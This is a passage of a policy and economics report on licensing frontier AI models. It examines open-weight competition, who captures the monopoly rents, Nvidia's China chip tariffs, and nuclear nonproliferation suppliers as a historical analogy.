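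The effect on new products was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. In its model, developers launch an app when they expect its revenue to exceed the cost of development. GDPR raised costs and made targeted advertising harder, so fewer projects were worth starting. More than a third of existing apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47 percent.

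The number of new apps that became successful fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall, because developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate a long-run loss of 32 percent in the value that consumers get from apps. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in eleven had decided against launching a finished app. Again, there was no unaffected group to compare against, because the law covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its maker is based.

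The 47 percent figure should not be applied to frontier AI. Many apps come from one person or a small team, and a lawyer's bill can decide whether they release one, while a company that challenges OpenAI must raise billions first. The supplier study is more relevant because it shows customers choosing which suppliers to use. A bank that wants to avoid trouble with regulators may likewise prefer an AI developer that officials have already tested, even if the law lets it buy from anyone. That would help the five companies that already have testing agreements with the US government.

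The European law also let any company enter the market if it was willing to comply, whereas under a restriction regime officials can refuse a company a licence.

### What keeps rivals out without a licence

The cost of building a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 8 to 43 in three years. A newcomer that raises enough money to build today's best model may be able to afford only a mediocre one by the time it has hired staff and built a cluster.

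Chips are a similar obstacle. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at about $725 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that such companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. Five of them already owned most of the world's AI computing power before Washington restricted the use of any model. A start-up can rent computing power from them, but it then pays their profit margin and may wait behind their other customers.

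Skilled researchers are also scarce, and a restriction can weaken the leaders' position by excluding foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They say up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. The June letter to Anthropic covered foreign employees, so in principle it barred much of the company's workforce from using its best models.

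An ordinary licence for closed models probably adds little to these barriers. China offers a rough check, since compulsory review there has not reduced the field to two or three developers. Every public-facing AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. Many of them are surely minor, and the total doesn't show how many companies could reach the frontier.

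It is harder to say how much the chip controls protect the leading companies, because the controls have applied to their most important challengers since 2022 and nobody has observed the present frontier race without them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed Moonshot AI's computing capacity within three days of the model's launch in July 2026, and that the company stopped taking new subscribers. With more chips, it could presumably have sold more. But Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away, and that the gap has narrowed. They also note that Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington approved limited sales, so part of the shortage is China's choice. The controls may have both weakened Moonshot's ability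 to sell its own service and made the company more willing to let others run its model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the strongest competition the leading companies face from outside their own group. A newcomer can start from published weights and avoid most of the cost of training, and any cloud company can sell access to the models.

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, which they find by taking an open model's score and looking up when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, some for general ability and some for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index and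 counts the days from the first closed model with an equal or better score to the public release of the open model's weights.

| Date of estimate | Source | Ability | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
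| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

The estimates use different tests, so comparing them does not show a trend. AISI, which used the same kind of tests throughout, found that the hacking gap, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, had since narrowed. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number does not show which abilities the open models have and which they lack. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

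Even so, the lead existed before the June 2026 ban, when open models were already three or four months behind. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 at 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, Kimi K3 at 95 days in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 days in November. There is no sign in these figures that the summer's restrictions lengthened the lag. Less than five months after Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5, anyone with enough computing power could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored higher on a general index.

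The lead is much larger in hacking, the work that worries governments most. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on two sets of hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In the first set, ExploitBench, a model tries to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

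The other test was an attack on the simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got about halfway on average, while the leading American models got most of the way. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and the testers could run only a few evaluations.

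The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but ordinary customers cannot buy those models without safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a security team testing its own systems may find this weaker model more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

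For everyday commercial work, open models compete more closely. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Open models are also cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents on the tasks it shared with Opus 4.5, which cost $12.50.

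Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose, Chinese open models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures overstate the models' share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But they do show that customers often switch models when switching is easy.

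### Why restricting open weights would matter more than licensing closed models

Open models limit how much developers can charge for closed ones. Many companies can host the same open model, and competition between them keeps its price fairly close to the cost of running it. A closed developer can charge that price plus whatever customers will pay for a model that is a few months better. Licensing closed models affects how many companies share that premium. Restricting open weights removes the cheap alternative, so the licensed companies would compete on price only with each other.

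A review that covers only closed models may shrink the leaders' advantage. If a 30-day wait had delayed Fable 5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that matched its score, would have arrived 34 days after it instead of 64. This assumes that Moonshot would have kept to its schedule, but if it learns from the answers of American models, the wait might have delayed its model too. As far as outsiders know, the White House framework covers only closed models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

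*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell 2026) reports that officials told companies in August 2026 that they were considering adding open models to the administration's AI framework. Because the framework is voluntary, it would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba, but the administration has also considered stronger measures, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. One was an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Amazon or Microsoft might be able to bear that liability, but a small hosting company probably could not, so the order would raise costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described.

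Raschka's figures can be used to estimate the effect of a full American ban on Chinese open models. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For customers who obeyed the ban, the leading companies' advantage over the nearest open alternative would almost double without any improvement in their own models.

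Such a ban would protect the leading companies mainly at home. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a company in Brazil or Indonesia could go on using Kimi unless its own government joined the ban. If a regime confined frontier AI to the United States and China, the protection would similarly depend on whether the licensed Chinese companies could still publish their weights, a detail that is easy to leave out of a proposal. If they could, people in dependent states would keep a cheap alternative. If both producer states forbade publication, the licensed companies would face much weaker competition everywhere.

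The industry is also divided over open models. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", Krywko reports. Nvidia publishes open models and sells chips to anyone who runs them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Lutnick and the treasury secretary in the week before officials presented a framework that exempts open models. Nvidia benefits from the exemption, but the timing does not prove that Huang won it. Amazon has interests on both sides, since it publishes Ergo and sells Anthropic's closed models.

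The safety argument for restricting open weights is strong. A developer can monitor a closed model, ban abusive users and withdraw the model if necessary, but AISI points out that publishing weights gives up these options permanently. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had taken security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A government could reasonably want to keep the next such model off the internet. Doing so would also remove the leading companies' cheapest competitors, which would benefit those companies just as much whether or not they had asked for the restriction.

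## Who collects the extra profit when the supply of frontier AI is restricted?

A licensed developer with fewer competitors can charge more, but it may have to pay the extra to its suppliers of chips and computing power. The government that grants the licence can also claim a share, the size of which depends largely on whether it charges for the licence or gives it away.

### Why free permits enrich the companies that hold them

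Suppose a government limits a service to 60 units a year. Each unit costs 20 to provide, including a normal return for investors, and at that quantity customers will pay 40. The limit creates a monopoly rent of 20 on each unit, or 1,200 a year.

If the government gives the 60 permits away, the companies that receive them keep the 1,200, which economists call a quota rent. If it auctions them, companies that expect to make 20 on each unit will bid up to 20 for a permit, and the treasury gets the 1,200. With a tax of 20 per unit and no limit on who may sell, competition holds the price before tax at 20, so customers pay 40 and buy 60 units, and the treasury again collects 1,200. Customers are equally badly off in all three cases.

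An auction raises less money if there are few bidders or they collude. A tax leaves the quantity uncertain, because the government has to guess how customers will respond. A government that wants a firm limit on the use of a dangerous model has a reason to prefer a quota, and it can still raise money by selling the permits.

The US government did not auction the permits in the AI Diffusion Rule or the approvals of June 2026. In exchange for approval, Anthropic promised to provide officials with staff, computing power and early access to its models. But officials and the company settled those terms in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether its promises were worth more or less than the approval.

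### What companies spend to win a permit

The usual measure of the harm from a monopoly counts only the purchases that the higher price prevents. It treats the extra profit as a transfer from customers to the company, which makes society no poorer. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), the economist Gordon Tullock objected that companies use up real resources competing for such transfers. He compared this to theft, where the stolen goods still exist but the burglar's effort and the victim's locks are a loss to society.

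Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in a 1974 article on import licences. She noted that companies build larger factories than they need when officials allot licences by factory size. The Diffusion Rule could have had a similar effect, because the more chips a company with a universal permit owned, the more it could place abroad.

In the extreme case, the companies applying for permits together spend as much as the permits are worth. They usually spend less, because a company with little chance of winning does not try very hard. Society loses the lawyers' time and the use of data centres that sit idle, but not the money paid to the treasury.

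### An illustration with six firms and three

The following example uses invented numbers. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 20 to supply. The firms are identical and each chooses how much to sell, which economists call Cournot competition. This model roughly fits AI because developers must commit to computing capacity before they can sell.

A firm that sells one more unit receives the price P, but it also lowers the price of each of the q units it already sells by 1. It stops expanding when the net gain, P − q, equals the unit cost of 20. With n firms, Q = nq, so 100 − nq − q = 20, and each firm sells q = 80/(n + 1). With six firms, each sells about 11.4 units, and with three, each sells 20.

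| | Six firms | Three firms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 31.4 | 40 | +8.6 |
| Units sold | 68.6 | 60 | −8.6 |
| Total profit | 784 | 1,200 | +416 |
| Consumer surplus | 2,351 | 1,800 | −551 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Suppose all six firms belong to the home country and 60 percent of buyers are foreign. Foreign buyers then lose 331 in consumer surplus and home buyers lose 220. The home country's firms gain 416, so the home country is 196 better off, while the world loses 135. A government that counts only its own citizens' gains and losses could reasonably favour this restriction.

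Foreigners lose even more if the three excluded firms are theirs, which is closer to what a restriction regime would do. They lose another 392 in profit, for a total loss of 722. The home country gains 588, and the world's loss is still 135.

The example leaves out the cost of developing a model, and including it could reverse the result for the world as a whole. If each firm must spend more than 45 on development, closing three of them saves more than the 135 that the world loses. Frontier models are expensive to develop, so these savings could be large. But the savings go to the firms' owners, so foreign buyers would still lose 331. The example also leaves out the possibility that rivalry may lead to better models.

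### How an open-weight model caps the price

If the illustration also includes a weaker open-weight model that sells for 15, nobody will pay more than 35 for a licensed model, because every customer would pay only 20 more for it than for the open-weight one.

The cap of 35 makes no difference when there are six firms, because they charge only 31.4. Three firms would charge 40 without the cap, so it lowers their price to 35. They sell 65 units at that price and make a total profit of 975. With the cap, cutting the number of firms from six to three adds 191 to total profit, less than half of what it adds without the cap.

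If the open model improves until customers will pay only 10 more for a licensed one, the price cap falls to 25. Three firms would then charge the same price as six, so using licences to exclude half the industry would bring the remaining firms more customers but no extra profit per unit. As open models improve, a licence for closed models becomes less valuable and its holders would gain more from a ban on open ones. With the cap at 35, a ban would raise the three firms' profits from 975 to 1,200, so they would gain from it if they spent less than 225 on lobbying.

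Anthropic charges much more than open models cost, but its prices have been falling. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions lowered its revenue by about $600 million in July to September 2026, the first full quarter after the June ban, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 3 percent of the quarter's sales. Competition outweighed any new power to raise prices that the summer's restrictions may have given Anthropic.

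### Where customers' money goes

Most of the profit in this industry goes to the company that designs the chips. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts, so readers can now compare a leading developer with its suppliers.

| Company | Role | Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip designer | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit |
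| Anthropic | Developer | Quarter to 30 September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI | Developer | Year 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion loss |

The first row comes from results Nvidia published in November. Anthropic's figures come from an amended share prospectus described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from a leaked statement rather than a public filing. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them.

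Nvidia's operating profit for one quarter was more than four times Anthropic's revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 percent. The remaining 25 percent, about $29 billion, had to cover payments to everyone who makes the hardware, including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to Nvidia's designs. The manufacturers may be very profitable too, but Nvidia keeps most of what its customers pay.

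Nvidia earns this profit because its chips are good and demand exceeds supply, not because frontier models are restricted. Its gross margin was already 73.4 percent a year earlier, before any of the American measures of 2026, and has barely changed since. Export controls have reduced its sales in China.

A limit on the number of developers could hurt Nvidia. In the illustration, three firms sell 12.5 percent fewer units than six do, so they would need fewer chips. Three large buyers can also bargain harder than six. Chip designers therefore have a financial reason to want many developers and many open models, whatever they think about safety.

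Cloud companies collect the next large share. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, or 58 percent of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter and this expense rose by about $4.3 billion, so roughly four-fifths of the extra revenue went on computing and infrastructure. The expense covers more than answering customers' requests, so it does not measure what an answer costs Anthropic.

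About $5 billion of the bill was for capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The owners of spare data centres could evidently charge for scarcity. Microsoft did well from OpenAI in a similar way, receiving close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025, which is more than OpenAI's entire revenue. However, cloud companies don't keep all of this, because chips and other equipment make up about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

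The cloud companies have also passed much of the risk to the developers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, including $121 billion for Google's cloud. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales. Tully calculated from an earlier version of the prospectus that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of $630 billion in such contracts. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June, Anthropic would lose revenue immediately but would presumably still owe most of these payments.

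### Can a company that loses money earn a rent?

Restriction may enrich Anthropic and OpenAI even though both have reported losses, because some of those losses are smaller than they look. Anthropic's reported loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 came mostly from an accounting rule. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) explains that investors held notes that convert into shares, and Anthropic had to record a loss when the value of those notes rose, even though it did not pay out the money. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

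Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without it, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its preferred measure, which also leaves out pay in shares, shows a margin of 15 percent. Pay in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders, so the true margin is lower. OpenAI's 2025 loss is much harder to discount, since the company spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion.

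A company can make a real loss and still earn rent, because rent is measured against what it would have earned without the restriction. Suppose that each firm in the illustration spends 450 on development. With six firms in the market, each makes 131 on its sales and loses 319 overall. With three, each makes 400 and loses 50, so the restriction is worth 269 to each remaining firm.

Developers may also spend their rent before it becomes profit. If three licensed companies each believe that the company with the best model will win most of the market, they will bid against one another for chips and researchers, and the higher margins on their sales will go to Nvidia, the cloud companies and highly paid staff. Customers abroad would still pay the higher price. Some of the spending would produce better models, which customers might value, so not all of it would be waste in Tullock's sense.

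The evidence so far favours the sceptics. Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third, and its prices also fell. A company newly protected from competition should see both rise. Expensive short-term computing explains much of the fall in the margin, and one quarter is weak evidence, but Anthropic's accounts show no sign that the restrictions of 2026 have brought it a monopoly rent.

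### Shareholders and trusted partners

When investors expect a company to earn higher profits in future, its share price rises immediately, and its current shareholders gain before the company earns those profits. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They ended the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), so buyers at the offer price gained about $14 billion in a day.

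There is no way to tell how much of this value comes from restriction. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, which is enough to explain a high price. But if investors expect protection from competition, later buyers pay for it in full and earn only a normal return. Tullock argued in 1975 that such owners fight to keep the protection because they would lose money if the government removed it, even though they never received the original windfall.

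Foreigners can buy the shares too. In the illustration where all the firms belong to the home country, foreigners as a group would have to receive 79 percent of the extra profit to break even, which is a very high proportion. Even then, the profit might go to a pension fund in Norway while a hospital in Kenya paid more for its software. Share ownership would not give foreigners control either. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) assigns 50.1 percent of shareholder votes on most matters to a company that Anthropic's co-founders own.

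Trusted partners gain an advantage over their rivals rather than money. When a developer may sell a model to only a few approved customers and does not raise its price to match, those customers get it for less than it is worth to them. A bank, for example, can find the flaws in its software months before its rivals can look for theirs, and it has not paid for that advantage. According to Chatham House, the European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it days later.

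Prices could in principle show how the developer and its partners divide this benefit. If Mythos 5 costs the same as Fable 5, its counterpart on general sale, the partners keep the whole benefit of being among the few with access. If Mythos 5 costs more, Anthropic may be collecting part of that benefit. A higher price would not prove this, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and security teams might pay extra for that even if anyone could buy the model.

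### Washington's share of Nvidia's sales to China

The American government has tried to collect the extra profit itself in one case, Nvidia's chip sales to China. In August 2025 it asked Nvidia for 15 percent of its Chinese revenue from the H20 chip, according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 there and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", as quoted in Caixin Global's *US to Allow Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China With 25% Cut* (2025).

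American law bars taxes on exports, so officials turned the payment into a tax on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Instead of going straight to China, the chips go through the United States for a security review, which lets the US government charge a tariff on them, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia’s China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

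Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes two US measures from January 2026. The first, a licensing rule, requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export and limits the processing power an exporter may send to China to less than half of what it ships to American customers. The second is a 25 percent tariff that exempts American data centres, start-ups, research and public bodies. Together they work as a quota and a tax. The tariff can fall on customers in any foreign country if their chips pass through the United States, so it taxes foreign but not domestic use.

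If the H200 earns Nvidia's average margin, Nvidia spends about $25 to supply every $100 worth of chips. A 25 percent tariff on the full price takes another $25 and leaves Nvidia with $50. By this rough calculation, the treasury gets a third of the gross profit and Nvidia gets two-thirds, unless Nvidia can raise its price and make Chinese customers pay part of the tariff.

The tariff has raised little money. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). If the tariff applied to all of these sales, it raised $600 million, less than 1 percent of Nvidia's operating profit for that quarter.

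American quotas were only part of the reason. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 by May, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But Beijing then restricted imports, and in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending its approval.

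The arrangement also shows a danger in letting the state collect the rent, because a government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve sales it would otherwise consider dangerous. AsiaOne reports that Washington eased its policy after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, told the Wall Street Journal that Nvidia's commercial interests seemed to have driven the deal more than national security did. The government's financial incentive is weak at present. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the potential gain at only 0.13 percent of American tax revenue. A finance ministry would find it harder to give up a similar share of the much larger foreign sales of frontier models.

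China could refuse the chips because it makes its own, even if those are worse and scarcer. Most dependent states have no chip industry, so they would have to pay the higher price or go without, whether the money went to Nvidia or to the American treasury.

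## Did nonproliferation rules enrich the nuclear companies of the supplier states?

Countries that want nuclear power but cannot make reactors or fuel have depended on foreign suppliers since the 1950s. The rules for this trade are the usual model for restricting AI. Half a century of evidence shows that they shielded the few companies that enrich uranium from new competitors, though not from bad years. Reactor makers gained much less, and American ones lost ground even though the US government had led the effort to tighten the rules.

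### The treaty and the suppliers' club

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire any, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and Article IV gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear technology, including "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Companies and national agencies still own the plants, because a 1946 plan for international ownership failed.

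Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige anyone to sell a particular item or to charge a fair price. Nor does it reserve exports for the five nuclear-weapon states, and some sellers were states that had renounced nuclear weapons. West Germany, one of these states, signed mainly because the treaty protected its civilian nuclear industry and exports, according to *Roots of animosity* (Hilfrich, 2014). In 1969 a German trade magazine argued that delaying signature would hurt the industry's competitiveness far more than signing would (Bandarra, 2021, *From Bonn with love*).

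In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspection of exported equipment and materials but did not cover know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it. The United States therefore convened secret talks with six other exporters: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The historian William Burr reconstructs the talks in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

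This club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1975 its members agreed to show "restraint" in selling the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that splits easily, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce material for power stations or bombs. The members also listed items they would export only under IAEA inspection. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export law.

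Burr's documents show that security was the main American motive. A State Department paper of July 1974 warned that unrestrained spread would make nuclear war significantly more likely, and also warned of a loss of American influence. Commercial interests helped attract members. Henry Kissinger's advisers expected France to cooperate partly because new enrichment plants elsewhere would undermine the French investment in enrichment. French officials feared appearing to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves.

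### How a supplier can profit

Supplier companies have their clearest advantage in enrichment. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, so a country without an enrichment plant must buy the service abroad. Four groups now do almost all of this work: Russia's Rosatom, France's Orano, a Chinese state company, and Urenco, which is British, Dutch and German. Having few sellers did not guarantee high prices, and it mattered most when capacity was short. The spot price fell from about $160 per unit of enrichment work in 2010 to under $40 in 2018, because Japan shut its reactors after the Fukushima accident and the industry had spare capacity. The price rose above $180 after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western buyers turned away from Russian supplies. The American enrichment company, USEC, which Washington had privatised in 1998, filed for bankruptcy in 2014 and did not survive in its old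 form to benefit from the higher prices.

Suppliers' governments also hold consent rights, so a buyer may need their permission before it enriches or reprocesses the supplied material or passes it to anyone else. Under the Urenco treaty, all three governments had to approve each transfer, and Bandarra notes that this made the German industry less competitive. These rights exist to prevent weapons programmes, but they also make it harder for a buyer to take its fuel to a competing company.

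Westinghouse, the American reactor maker, has tried to use export controls directly against a competitor. In 2022 it sued South Korea's state nuclear companies, arguing that their reactor contained its technology and that they needed American permission to export it. A judge dismissed the case because only the government can enforce the export rules. The companies settled in January 2025. Korean newspapers later reported that the Koreans had agreed to pay Westinghouse $175 million in licence fees, and to buy $650 million of its goods and services, for every reactor they export. Westinghouse's intellectual property claims probably account for part of these terms, but the threat that the United States would refuse permission to export must also have helped it.

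Long service contracts result more from engineering than from nonproliferation rules. A reactor can run for 60 years, and its fuel assemblies and many of its parts have to fit one design, so the company that sells the reactor has an advantage in selling the fuel, parts and services it needs later. Changing suppliers can take many years. Ukraine first tested Westinghouse fuel in its Soviet-designed reactors in 2005 but did not stop buying Russian fuel altogether until after the 2022 invasion.

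Accident law also protects suppliers. Two international conventions, signed in Paris in 1960 and in Vienna in 1963, "channel" liability to the plant's operator. People harmed by an accident can claim from the operator without proving fault, and the operator must carry insurance. But they generally cannot sue the company that made the reactor, and national law may limit how much they can recover in total. In 2016 a Tokyo court rejected a suit against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi over Fukushima because Japanese law makes only the operator liable. Channelling helps victims, who do not have to work out which contractor was to blame. But it also lets a company sell a reactor abroad without bearing most of the cost of an accident. Both conventions are older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so restriction did not create this benefit.

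### Brazil's "deal of the century"

Westinghouse won the contract for Brazil's first power reactor with the lowest bid and financing from the US Export-Import Bank, and it expected to build more. Then, in July 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts to supply enriched uranium because its plants could not meet demand. According to Gall (1976), in *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all*, the commission also attached conditions to its existing commitments to 45 foreign reactors, including two in Brazil. A Westinghouse spokesman said the company thought it had the Brazilian business "locked up" until the fuel contracts fell through.

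Brazil also wanted its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, which American policy forbade Westinghouse to sell. In June 1975 Brazil signed with West Germany instead. The agreement covered up to eight reactors and the whole fuel cycle. It was worth about 12 billion marks, the largest export deal in German history. The reactors were to be built by Kraftwerk Union, a joint venture of Siemens and AEG that hoped to compete with General Electric and Westinghouse worldwide. Gall points out that Siemens had developed the reactor's basic design under a Westinghouse licence.

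American officials objected that Brazil, which had not signed the treaty, could use what it learned to build a bomb. German officials suspected that the Americans wanted the order for themselves. When Washington asked for a delay in 1975, Peter Hermes, who led the German negotiators, warned that the Americans might "ultimately step in". Chancellor Helmut Schmidt later acknowledged that President Carter had idealistic motives, but told Italy's prime minister that American industry, politicians and unions also had competitive ones. His foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, called the American approach "technological colonialism".

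The Germans had commercial motives of their own. According to Hermes, only 40 percent of the nuclear industry's business was domestic, and Schmidt confronted the US secretary of state with figures on the German jobs at stake. When the Americans offered to guarantee Brazil's fuel if it gave up enrichment, Hermes objected that American uranium would compete with Urenco's. Brazil rejected the offer too, because it would leave the country in a "permanent position of dependence".

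Hilfrich thinks Germany's own interest in exports influenced its view of American motives, and he is probably right. American restrictions were part of the reason Westinghouse had lost the contract. In *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, the US embassy doubted that American firms would join ventures or sell new technology in Brazil in future. Carter's officials also wanted a moratorium that would have bound every exporter, including American ones. The deal also carried a real risk of proliferation. Hellmuth Roth, a disarmament specialist in the German foreign office, called it "self-delusion" to think the deal compatible with nonproliferation. South Africa, which had obtained the same experimental enrichment process from West Germany, later used it to make nuclear explosives.

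The deal did not make Kraftwerk Union a major exporter either. Only one of the eight planned reactors went into service. For enriching uranium, Brazil's first choice had been Urenco's more efficient centrifuges, but the Dutch and British governments vetoed their export.

### Did exporters act for money?

The statistical evidence suggests that governments mostly shared nuclear technology for reasons other than economic gain. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and argues that states help their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* studies the smaller set of transfers that most directly help a weapons programme and finds no support for economic explanations.

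These studies explain why governments approve exports, but they don't show who profits. A sale that a government backs to strengthen an alliance can still enrich the seller. Close studies of particular exporters also find a larger role for commerce. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026) traces French, Canadian and West German exports to Asia between 1968 and 1978 and finds that they reflected commercial interests and national prestige as well as American pressure and the buyers' wish for independence.

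Rivalry between the superpowers often made suppliers more generous. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union gave up secrecy and began sharing nuclear technology with their allies. Each led a bloc that it wanted to keep loyal. In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller (2019) argue that each could shame the other for withholding technology or outbid it with a better offer, and that the two could also cooperate to set limits, as they did when they created the IAEA. A dependent state had the most to gain while the two were still competing for its loyalty.

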